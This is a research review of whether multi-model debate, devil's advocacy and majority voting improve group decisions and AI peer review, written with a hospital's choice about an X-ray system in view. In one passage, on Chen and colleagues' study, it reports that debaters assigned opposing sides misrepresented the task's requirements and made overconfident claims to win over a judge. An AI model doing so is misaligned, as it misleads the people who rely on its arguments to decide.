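Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a language model could help groups decide when each member has information the others lack. They put 414 people into 138 groups of three, and each group used a text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, everyone saw the same four attributes, and each person saw two more that the others did not. The best candidate was the one with the most attributes rated exceptional.

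In two thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat and scored how helpful each of three possible messages would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate's challenge. The score for a challenge rose when people agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. If the highest-scoring message passed 70 out of 100, the model sent it, either to the whole group or privately to one person. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not supply the answer.

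All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a model (32.6%). The figure was 26 of 46 (56.5%) with public messages and the same with private ones. This is a large improvement, but the devil's advocate was one of three interventions, and Córdova and colleagues did not test it alone. The summaries or the nudges may have caused most of the improvement.

Sharing more facts doesn't fully explain the improvement. Each group's members held six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without a model revealed 1.7 of them on average, and groups that received public messages revealed 2.3. Groups that received private messages revealed only 1.9, too small an increase to rule out chance, yet they chose correctly as often as the groups that received public messages. This may be partly because the model helped some groups agree on an answer that most of their members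 had already found. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a model as without one.

For the hospital, the number of facts revealed matters more than the number of unanimous votes. Even the best groups left more than half of the private facts unsaid. Córdova and colleagues also leave open whether such a facilitator helps when a decision has no correct answer. Researchers have also given hidden profiles to groups of models, but the hospital's debaters would face one only if they received different documents.

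### Does the opponent have to mean it?

An assigned opponent may disagree only because someone asked them to. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared assigned disagreement with genuine disagreement in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three people already favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers checked whether the groups sought out information that supported their favoured option and neglected the rest. Genuine disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy did.

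One explanation is that people argue badly for views they do not hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reviews research in which devil's advocates made superficial or unpersuasive arguments and their colleagues came to dislike them. These problems may not apply to a language model, which can write a fluent case for either side and has no standing in the group to lose.

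Another explanation, which applies fully to models, is that a person who really disagrees has usually noticed something the others missed or cares about something they do not. An instance told to disagree can produce objections, but it has no such advantage when it shares a model and a brief with its opponent.

This gives the hospital a reason to reconsider assigning sides by coin toss. If one instance opens in favour of a trial and the other in favour of switching on now, each could argue for the option it already prefers, and the hospital could toss a coin only when the openings agree. The evidence is indirect. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured how people looked for information, so their result applies most to debaters that can search the hospital's records and less to those that can only work from a fixed set of facts.

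A model can also pass on real dissent from people. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat system in which a member who is afraid to disagree openly sends an objection to the model in private. The model rewords it and presents it to the group as its own. A junior radiologist who doubted the X-ray system could use such a channel to object without openly contradicting a head of department. But colleagues who think the model is only disagreeing as a matter of routine may give the objection less weight than a radiologist's doubt deserves.

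### Language models as the opposition

A related experiment suggests that people accept opposition from a model fairly well. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors' opinion. Every group made one decision in ordinary chat and another in a chat where a model posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

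On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the group's decision process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 when the model took part, and satisfaction with the decision itself rose from 5.31 to 5.89. In most of the management experiments, assigned opposition lowered satisfaction. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were better, and people can be satisfied with a bad decision. The juniors' sense that they could speak safely did not clearly improve, although one said in an interview that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A senior found the counterarguments useful at first but later began to ignore them.

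Han and Martelaro tested opposition on a task without a correct answer, which makes their experiment the closest to the hospital's case. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After writing a first draft, a third reviewed their own work without help. Another third read guidance on how to think through conflicts between the people a design affects. The rest received two rounds of four objections from a deliberately adversarial model, each written from the viewpoint of someone the design might harm. All the students then revised their drafts.

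| Average per student | Own review | Written guidance | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Felt the activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

The model's objections made students edit far more of their ideas than reviewing alone did. One student had proposed a chatbot to answer residents' questions and, after an objection about older people without smartphones, changed it to pass callers on to the city's call centre. But the written guidance, which followed the same steps as the model's instructions, had most of the same effect, and the difference in edits between those two groups could be due to chance. In Prakash's experiment, a structured format alone also came close to matching the staged debate.

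The model did better on the range of objections. It raised every concern that the unaided students raised, most of those raised by students with the written guidance, and some that neither group raised. This is some evidence that assigning a model to argue against an idea can help readers see more of the possible concerns. About half of the labels students gave the objections were "useful" and about a quarter were "not useful", so they still had to sort the good points from the bad. Han and Martelaro warn that the model could not show how common or important a concern was among real residents, and that students might treat an idea as tested once it had held up against the model's objections.

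The students could also mark parts of their designs as settled before the second round, and 11 of the 15 who worked with the model used this to exempt ideas from further objections. Some protected their plan to use a chatbot or another form of AI, and one protected the principle "prioritize efficiency". A hospital board with the same control could exempt the claim that the X-ray system is accurate, and the debate would then not test the assumption that most needs checking.

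## Does debate give more accurate answers than independent samples at equal cost?

On questions with a known answer, debate usually beats a single pass but seldom beats a majority vote over independent samples that costs the same or less. Early results looked more favorable. Du and colleagues reported in 2023, as Ferreira and colleagues recount, that debate among instances of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly improved arithmetic, factual answers and short biographies compared with a single instance.

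Many early papers used baselines too weak to show whether debate itself helped. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, an evaluation on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, notes that the papers introducing several well-known designs did not compare them with chain-of-thought prompting on the standard tests. Liang and colleagues, for example, made that comparison only on a set of counter-intuitive arithmetic puzzles.

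The evaluation tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Most did not consistently beat a single chain of thought, and most lost to a majority vote. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.7% with a chain of thought and 82.1% with a vote, while the five debate designs scored between 67.9% and 80.4%. There were exceptions, such as competition mathematics, where two designs beat the vote by one or two points.

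Scoring errors may also have made debate look better than it was, because a program has to find an answer in the model's text before grading it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, graded answers to school maths problems in two ways. With Du and colleagues' grading method, debate scored 75.3% and a majority vote 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told every instance to write its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

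### A vote without the debate

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of exchanging them. Five instances of a small model each answered a question, and a majority vote decided the final answer. In the debate, the instances also read one another's answers and revised their own for two rounds before the vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

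| Test | Qwen2.5 7B: single pass | Debate | Vote | Llama 3.1 8B: single pass | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| School maths problems | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
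| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless text | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The vote has a higher average than debate for both models, with five calls per question instead of fifteen. Much of its lead comes from the two maths tests. The methods are closer on the other tests, and debate is sometimes ahead, though only by two questions out of 126 on formal logic with Qwen.

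Extending the debate from two rounds to five did not help, with averages of 70.5% and 67.6% after five. A design in which a central instance combined the others' answers did worse than a single pass, averaging 65.5% and 60.9% after two rounds. This result is a reason for concern about relying on a synthesiser, at least with models this small. Choi and colleagues also tried three instances of GPT-4 on four of the tests, and one round of debate scored within one percentage point of the vote on each.

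### Why exchange alone need not bring beliefs closer to the truth

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of what each instance believes. An instance gives every possible answer a weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Suppose a question has two options, and three identical instances each start with a weight of 6 on the right one and 4 on the wrong one. Each instance then believes the right answer to a degree of 0.6, which is also its chance of giving that answer. (Formally, the weights define a Dirichlet distribution. The instance draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws its answer from those probabilities.)

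In a round of debate, every instance reads all three answers, including its own. Each answer it reads adds 1 to the weight of the option that the answer names. On average, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of the three answers are right, so the expected new belief is

(6 + 1.8) ÷ (10 + 3) = 0.6.

A particular debate can still go either way. If all three answers are right, the belief rises to 9/13, or 0.69, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 6/13, or 0.46. Once each outcome counts in proportion to its probability, the rises and falls cancel exactly. The same holds for any belief *p*, total weight *S* and number of answers *n*:

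expected new belief = (*pS* + *np*) ÷ (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A sequence like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a *martingale*. The same argument applies in every round, so a longer debate does not change the expected belief either.

Voting is more accurate than a single instance because it amplifies a small lead. If each instance is right 60% of the time, a majority of three independent instances is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of five 68.3%. Accuracy approaches 100% as votes are added, as long as the right answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, adding votes makes it more likely to win. Exchanging answers before the vote can weaken the benefit slightly. In the example, a vote after one round of debate is right 64.6% of the time, because instances that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

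Debate can help only if one of the assumptions behind this result fails. One assumption is that each instance's belief matches the average belief of the instances it reads. Identical instances that all read one another satisfy this, but different models may not. When a better and a weaker model debate, the one that is easier to sway moves further towards the other. The average belief in the right answer therefore rises if the weaker model is easier to sway and falls if the better one is.

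A more important assumption is that instances count answers without judging the reasons for them, so a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. To test what would happen if right answers had an advantage, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop instances from abandoning a right answer. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. A real system has no answer key, so they also tried having each instance keep its answer if the majority agreed with it. In two-round debates with Qwen, this raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

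The model also leaves out new evidence, such as the hospital's night rota if only one debater has seen it.

The theory only roughly fits real debates. The average accuracy of the individual instances stayed nearly flat on several tests, but Qwen's fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth on formal logic, where the theory predicts no decline. One likely cause is that instances tend to conform to one another.

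### Making the costs equal

Choi and colleagues gave debate the larger budget. In a September 2026 study of 23 small models, Ferreira and colleagues instead gave debate and the vote nine generated answers each. Averaged over four tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense, a single instance scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The difference between debate and the vote was not statistically significant on three of the tests, and the vote scored 2.3 points higher on common sense. Debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, enough for the vote to use about 30 samples.

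Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that makes debate look worse than it is. A debate's transcript grows every round, and some models write so much that it fills their context window, leaving no room for an answer. The scoring program then counts the empty reply as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points. When the researchers reran the affected debates with larger windows, the gap fell to less than 0.1 points. Earlier studies that found debate clearly worse than voting may contain the same error.

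Self-correction, like voting, is an alternative to debate that uses less compute. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares it with debate. Ten instances of a small model answered hard questions, revised their answers twice, and then voted. Before revising, each instance read the other nine's answers in the debates, but reread only its own in the self-correction condition. The maths questions were school problems with the numbers replaced by unusually large ones, and the science and logic questions came from difficult parts of MMLU. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last column.

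| Test and model | Single pass | Debate | Self-correction | Debate's tokens ÷ self-correction's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 3.4 |
| Hard maths, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 2.2 |
| Hard maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 3.3 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 2.8 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 2.2 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 2.7 |

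Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row and cost less than half as much, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Comparing debate only with a single pass can overstate its benefit. Qwen's accuracy on hard maths more than doubled with debate, but it rose just as much when the instances revised their answers alone.

Bertalanič and Fortuna added a control in which the instances were given solutions to unrelated problems before revising. Qwen then scored 63.2% on hard maths, 4.4 percentage points more than when it was given other instances' solutions to the same problem. The unrelated solutions may have helped by supplying useful arithmetic. In the debates, each instance also saw only about 140 tokens of another's reasoning. Longer arguments might have been more persuasive, but they would have used even more tokens.

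Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave each method the same ceiling of 960 generated tokens per question. They compared a single answer, a vote over three samples and a debate between two instances with a moderator. The best method depended on the model and the test:

| Test and model | Single pass | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
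| Questions that combine several facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Questions that combine several facts, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| School maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| School maths problems, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate's only win did not come at equal token use. The comparison set only a ceiling on usage, and on those questions the debates typically generated 518 tokens while the votes generated 26.

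That win was the net result of 47 questions out of 300 where debate corrected the vote's answer and 37 where it spoiled a right one. Debate did best where the three samples had all disagreed, correcting 16 answers and spoiling two. But 17 of the 47 corrections came on questions where all three samples had given the same wrong answer. The hospital could miss corrections like these if it ran a debate only when the instances' openings disagreed, because instances that agree may share a mistaken assumption.

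These comparisons all use small or older models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones because the strongest models get nearly everything right on standard tests, so debate has little to improve. The results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, or for problems hard enough to challenge them.

### Mixing different models

Debates between different models are often more accurate than debates between copies of one model. On MMLU, ICLR Blogposts reports 75.0% for three instances of GPT-4o-mini, 84.2% for three of Llama 3.1 70B, and 88.2% for one GPT-4o-mini with two Llamas. But a team of one GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Claude Haiku scored 71.9%, lower than either single-model team.

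Comparing debate with a vote among the same models can show whether such gains come from the debate or just from the mixture of models. Ferreira and colleagues made this comparison for 80 teams of three different models. Debates averaged 88.4% accuracy and votes 89.4%. On some knowledge tests, weak teams scored at least ten points higher than their best member after debating, and higher still when they voted instead. Teams of four different models, with one of them used twice, did about equally well with either method.

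Giving copies of one model different personas is a poor substitute for using different models. Choi and colleagues found one promising case in professional medicine, where instances cast as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists scored 84.2% when they debated and 82.4% when they voted. But on school maths, voting beat every debate among personas. Ferreira and colleagues found that personas generally made small models less accurate. Even three nearly identical personas lowered their scores by four to seven points on three of the tests, so differences between the personas did not cause the loss.

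For the hospital, this is a reason to have different models write the openings. Models in a mixed team seem to share fewer mistakes, which can help a synthesiser even without rebuttals.

### Where debate wins

The best evidence that the exchange itself can help comes from error detection. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of debate in which pairs of different models looked for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. In competitive debates, each model tried to convince a judge of its assigned side. In consensus debates, the models tried to agree. In collaborative debates, which the paper introduced, each model supplied evidence that the other had missed and conceded the points the other had right. The models also had to quote their evidence, and the system checked that the quotations were exact.

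The scores below are averages over ten runs. They use F2, an accuracy measure out of 100 that penalises missed errors more than false alarms.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B (similar ability) | GPT-4o-mini with Mistral Small (weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| Consensus debate | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 | 79.4 |

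With a partner of similar ability, collaborative debate beat the stronger model working alone by 2.6 points. It also beat a vote over 14 samples from either model at a matched number of tokens, and a vote over samples from both models, even when that vote used 28 calls. This is a small exception to the usual result, and it disappears when the partner is much weaker. It fits the martingale argument, because exchange can improve beliefs only if true evidence has an advantage over false evidence, and checking quotations provides that advantage.

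The competitive debates, which assigned opposing sides, are a warning for the hospital. Chen and colleagues saw debaters misrepresent the task's requirements and make overconfident claims to win over the judge. They also prove that competition guarantees nothing in the worst case. If the judge can learn nothing from the messages, it may as well ignore them, and then neither debater has a reason to make its messages informative. The proof does not rule out competitive debates that help, and some experiments have found them when the judge knew less than the debaters.

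Other tests of assigned opposition gave similar results. Liang and colleagues' method did worst of the five designs in most of ICLR Blogposts' tests. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.9% with this method and 72.9% with a chain of thought. ICLR Blogposts attributes the method's poor results to its instruction that one debater must counter whatever the other says.

The hospital's debaters are in a somewhat better position than two opposed debaters arguing over whether an answer contains an error, one of whom always has to defend a falsehood. There are true points in favour of both "switch on now" and "trial first", so an honest debater always has something to say. The hospital would still do well to add checked quotations to its schedule, which already provides for concessions, and to tell its debaters to inform the synthesiser instead of trying to win.

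Debate had mixed results on legal reasoning. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether articles of Japanese law support a given statement. In one example, the law lets a guardian cancel an adult ward's contracts, except those for daily necessities, so it does not support the statement that the guardian may cancel a purchase of daily necessities. Three model instances with different expert personas debated each question, then either sought a consensus or voted.

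Nguyen and colleagues found that debate beat a vote over independent samples with two of the four models. With Qwen3 30B, debate scored 88.5% by consensus, against 80.7% for the vote. With Qwen3 8B, it scored 89.4% when the debaters voted at the end, against 83.0%. It lost with Qwen3 32B (88.6% against 90.0%) and Llama 3.1 8B (68.5% against 73.1%). However, the baseline was weak because it used only three samples, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical. The three question sets were also small, with 73 to 109 questions each. The results therefore show that debate can help with legal questions, but not that it beats a vote of equal cost.

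The largest gains come from puzzles whose answers are easy to check. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, three instances had to work out which characters in a puzzle always tell the truth, which always lie and which may do either. Each instance first proposed a full solution, and then they debated the characters one at a time. The table shows the percentage of puzzles they solved by majority vote.

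| Characters in the puzzle | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% |

A solution to such a puzzle is hard to find but easy to test. If an instance proposes that Rachel always tells the truth, the others can check whether her statement is true under the proposed roles. This gives sound objections an advantage over unsound ones. When instances followed reasoning that a separate model had rated as sound, they reached the right role more than 90% of the time.

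But the debates used many more calls than the vote over three first answers they were compared with. A stronger model could also break ties at the end. A fairer comparison would draw many independent solutions and use a short program to test each one against the statements. The hospital can check some of its facts in a similar way, but not its value judgments.

### What accuracy leaves out

A debate can expose an assumption without changing the answer, or reach the right answer but omit a tradeoff. Suppose the six-month trial is the better option, and the hospital's instances choose it because one of them corrects a mistake about how many scans arrive each night. An accuracy score would count this as a success even if the synthesis omitted that some patients would miss out on earlier scan readings for six months.

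ICLR Blogposts notes that most test questions require only a single piece of knowledge. Once an instance has that piece, further considerations don't help it, so these questions give a debate little opportunity to show breadth. The hospital's decision, by contrast, depends on the rota, the machines, the patients and the board's values.

Two of the studies also tested free text, but neither measured how well it covered the considerations behind a decision. Choi and colleagues had instances debate their summaries of 30 news articles, and the summaries' overlap in wording with reference summaries barely changed over three rounds. Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists. Of the claims that a reference article could confirm or contradict, 55.6% were correct after debate and 64.6% when the researchers pooled nine independent biographies. Part of that difference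 may come from the pooling method, but the result still suggests that debate does not make free text more truthful.

The martingale argument does not settle whether debate improves coverage either. Belief in one answer can rise only if belief in the others falls, so the changes can cancel out. But a synthesiser that reads nine answers can keep a point that only one of them makes, so its list of considerations can grow without losing any. It remains open whether having to answer an opponent leads a model to considerations that nine independent attempts would miss.

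## Does debate raise considerations that a single pass misses?

Asking a model the same question several times helps only with considerations that it has some chance of raising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pass has a 30% chance of raising each consideration that bears on the hospital's decision. A single pass then misses 70% of them on average. Three independent passes miss a consideration only if all three fail to raise it, so together they miss an average of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

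Now suppose the model raises ten of the considerations with a probability of 0.6 each and never raises the other ten. A single pass still misses 70% of the list on average. Three passes miss, on average, 6.4% of the first ten (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) and all of the other ten, or 53% of the whole list. The ten that the model never raises are *blind spots*, and extra passes will not reveal them.

| Independent passes | Missed if every consideration has a 0.3 chance | Missed if half have a 0.6 chance and half have none |
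|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% |

Ten passes is what the baseline for the eleven-call schedule allows. In general, if consideration *i* appears in one pass with probability *p*ᵢ, then *n* independent passes miss, on average, a share equal to

the mean of (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ over all considerations.

With more than one pass and a fixed average probability, this share is smallest when all the probabilities are equal and grows as they spread apart.

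An instruction to argue for a side therefore helps most when it raises the probabilities that are near zero. Suppose it raises the probability of finding each of the easier ten from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves the blind spots at zero. One pass then finds 40% of the list instead of 30%, but three passes together still miss 50%. If it instead raises the probability for each blind spot to 0.2, one pass also finds 40%, but three passes together miss only 29%.

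Assigning opposing sides can also help by making the instances differ. Suppose a neutral pass mentions the risk of a misplaced scan with probability 0.3, so two neutral passes both miss it 49% of the time. If the debater for switching on now mentions it with probability 0.05 and the debater for the trial with probability 0.55, the average is still 0.3, but both miss it only 43% of the time. Rebuttals can help too, because a debater might think of the night rota only after reading a claim that patients will get treatment sooner.

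But a single instance told to list the strongest objections to its own advice might find the same points. To show that the arguing matters, a debate has to beat both independent passes and a single pass with that instruction.

### Do different models share blind spots?

Most evidence on this question comes from peer review, where experts read a scientific paper before publication and list its weaknesses. Researchers can check how many of the experts' points a model also raises.

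*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers separately, without debating each other. Forty-five scientists then rated 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. Another model identified which criticisms made the same point, after the researchers had checked it against pairs they labelled by hand.

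One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of a human reviewer's points on average, and the three together raised 46.3%. If every point had been equally likely to appear and the models had been independent, the three would have raised about 61%. The observed 46.3% is much closer to the example with blind spots. If each model independently had a 51% chance of raising each of about half the human points, and no chance of raising the rest, one reviewer would raise 27% and three would raise 46%. Other mixtures would also fit, so this does not prove that half of the points were blind spots, but it suggests that the models tended to miss the same ones.

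The AI reviewers also repeated each other more than human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers and found that both made the same point in 21% of AI pairs, compared with 3% of human pairs. Human reviews contained about twice as many points, which makes any one pair less likely to match, but that explains only part of the gap.

The researchers limited each AI review to five points, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the limit may have excluded weaknesses that a model could identify. In a later test on 78 papers, they raised the limit for a single reviewer based on GPT-5.4 from five points to 15. Its coverage of the good human points rose from 26.6% to 42.3%, and its own points were no less likely to be good. Any comparison between a debate and a single pass should therefore let both write lists of the same length, or the debate may win only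 because it produces more text.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026), the largest of these studies, tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The pooled reviews of all eight models still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. That is more than we would expect if the models missed points independently. As a rough comparison, eight independent reviewers who each had a 27% chance of raising any given point would together miss only 8%.

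In that experiment, the models first reviewed in parallel, then went through a conference's rebuttal, discussion and final decision stages. The models exchanged views, but reviewers in a normal conference aren't assigned sides. The models' shared errors persisted through these stages. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

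Mueller and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. This is discouraging for the hospital, because two of the remedies resemble what a debate designer would try first. But the researchers were trying to improve scores, and a remedy that fails at that can still add a useful point to the list.

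Newsroom America reports that nine models used the reviews to decide whether to accept or reject each submission. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of the submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The same models decided in both cases, so the difference came from the reviews. The hospital's synthesiser also has to judge from what other instances wrote, so it may inherit the debaters' blind spots.

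### Are the human lists a fair standard?

Human reviewers also miss most of one another's points. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of another's points, slightly fewer than an AI reviewer did. A human review is therefore far from a complete list of a paper's weaknesses, and a model that misses its points may have found other real problems.

Of the points the models raised, 26% matched nothing in any human review of the paper. The scientists judged 82% of these unmatched points correct. They judged 48% correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 55% of the points that humans had also raised. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* gives no credit for unmatched points in its main measure of missed weaknesses.

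Humans and models miss partly different considerations, so for the hospital, adding one list from a radiologist and another from a night-shift doctor might reveal more than adding a third debater.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reach a much more favorable conclusion about AI reviewers. They used 134 reviews written by well-paid experts for a Harvard service that gives researchers feedback on papers before journal submission. For each of the 124 papers, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one review with the same instructions as the experts and another with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. Each AI review came from a single instance, with no debate or panel.

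In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and on separate topics such as methods, framing and sources. In a later check, GPT-5.5 also read the paper under review and preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which review was AI-written, and they also preferred the AI review in most cases. Relative to their length or number of claims, the AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

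In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that one model may favor another's work because models produce similar reasoning, and that editors who have not read a paper closely cannot judge how deep a review goes. King and Worthington partly anticipated these objections. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge was responding only to the prose, and they checked the reviews' claims against the papers.

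Even if their result holds fully, it does not conflict with the evidence on blind spots. A judge can prefer one review to another when both omit the same weakness, and ten excellent reviews can all make nearly the same points. King and Worthington say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewers. They also mention a comparison of reviews for 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

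In the study of *Nature* papers, scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's points correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers overlapped with one another far more than the humans did. For the hospital, this makes a single pass hard to improve on. If the first instance already writes better advice than most consultants, and the next nine write much the same advice, a debate has to add the few points that all ten leave out.

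### What do the models leave out?

Pooling works better when every listed point is an error that a reader can check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools, which worked in parallel. The best found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93.

All seven errors that none of them found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Seven cases are few, and the experiment did not measure false alarms. But an unstated assumption is also an omission. Advice to switch the X-ray system on now contains nothing about doctors at night, so a critic has to notice that the information is missing.

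*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found a similar limit in a larger test. It tested 11 models, again separately, on 200 papers that contained 717 known issues. Together, the models found 645 of the issues, or 90%. They were worst at spotting overclaims, where a paper's text claimed more than its mathematics supported. The average model found 35% of these, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results, and every model missed the same 21 of the 131 overclaims. The hospital faces this kind of problem when a supplier's brochure claims more than the supplier's trials showed.

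Human reviewers also comment on missing content more often than models do. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a software project. Of the human comments, 24.6% concerned something missing from the file, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments, which more often concerned formatting. Three AI reviewers, each working alone with the same change and all the project files, reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 human concerns. These figures are low partly because an AI comment counted only if it raised the same concern in the same direction and supported it with an exact quotation. Even so, human comments often addressed whether a rule should exist at all, while AI comments seldom did.

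Some of the gaps follow from habits the models share. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) compared human and AI reviewers on 685 papers and reports that the models often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it. A model with this habit will almost never object to a paper's novelty, however good it is at finding errors. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* adds that AI reviews are too similar, both for the same paper and across different papers, which suggests that some of their objections are generic.

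The hospital's debaters could easily do the same. An instance told to oppose a new system will probably mention cost, staff training and data protection, because those objections apply to almost any new hospital system. It might never address whether faster reports change what happens to a patient at three in the morning. Authors at AAAI-26, an AI conference that gave every paper an AI review, had a related complaint. Li notes that they preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but ranked weak judgment of the big picture among the AI reviews' three worst faults.

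### Would better instructions or a division of labour do as well?

A hospital may not need a second debater if different instructions can raise the low probabilities. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers inserted errors into 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and asked Claude Code to find them. Changing only the prompt raised the share of errors this single reviewer found by more than 30 percentage points, without any debate. The new prompt also made the tool do far more work, such as running calculations, so better wording and extra computing both contributed.

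Another option is to divide the task so that each instance looks for fewer things. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, tested this with 300 synthetic credit memos, the documents a bank writes when deciding whether to lend to someone. Each memo had to meet six requirements, such as stating the applicant's income consistently. Liu compared a single instance that checked all six requirements with three instances of the same model that checked two each. The three instances did not argue or read one another's work.

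Some of the defects came with innocent-sounding explanations. One memo, for example, gave a monthly income of 37,000 Taiwan dollars, then tested whether the applicant could afford the loan on an income of 31,700, "net of NT$5,300 in non-recurring overtime". The explanation makes sense by itself but contradicts the rest of the memo. Such a defect resembles a hidden assumption more than a wrong sum does, because a reader has to question a sentence that sounds reasonable to find it.

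Three of the models had missed some of these explained defects when working alone, and dividing the task raised the share they caught by eight to ten percentage points. It also caused more false alarms on all four models. Liu then compared the team with a simpler method, which ran the single instance three times and reported every defect found in any run. The table gives percentages for defects of all kinds.

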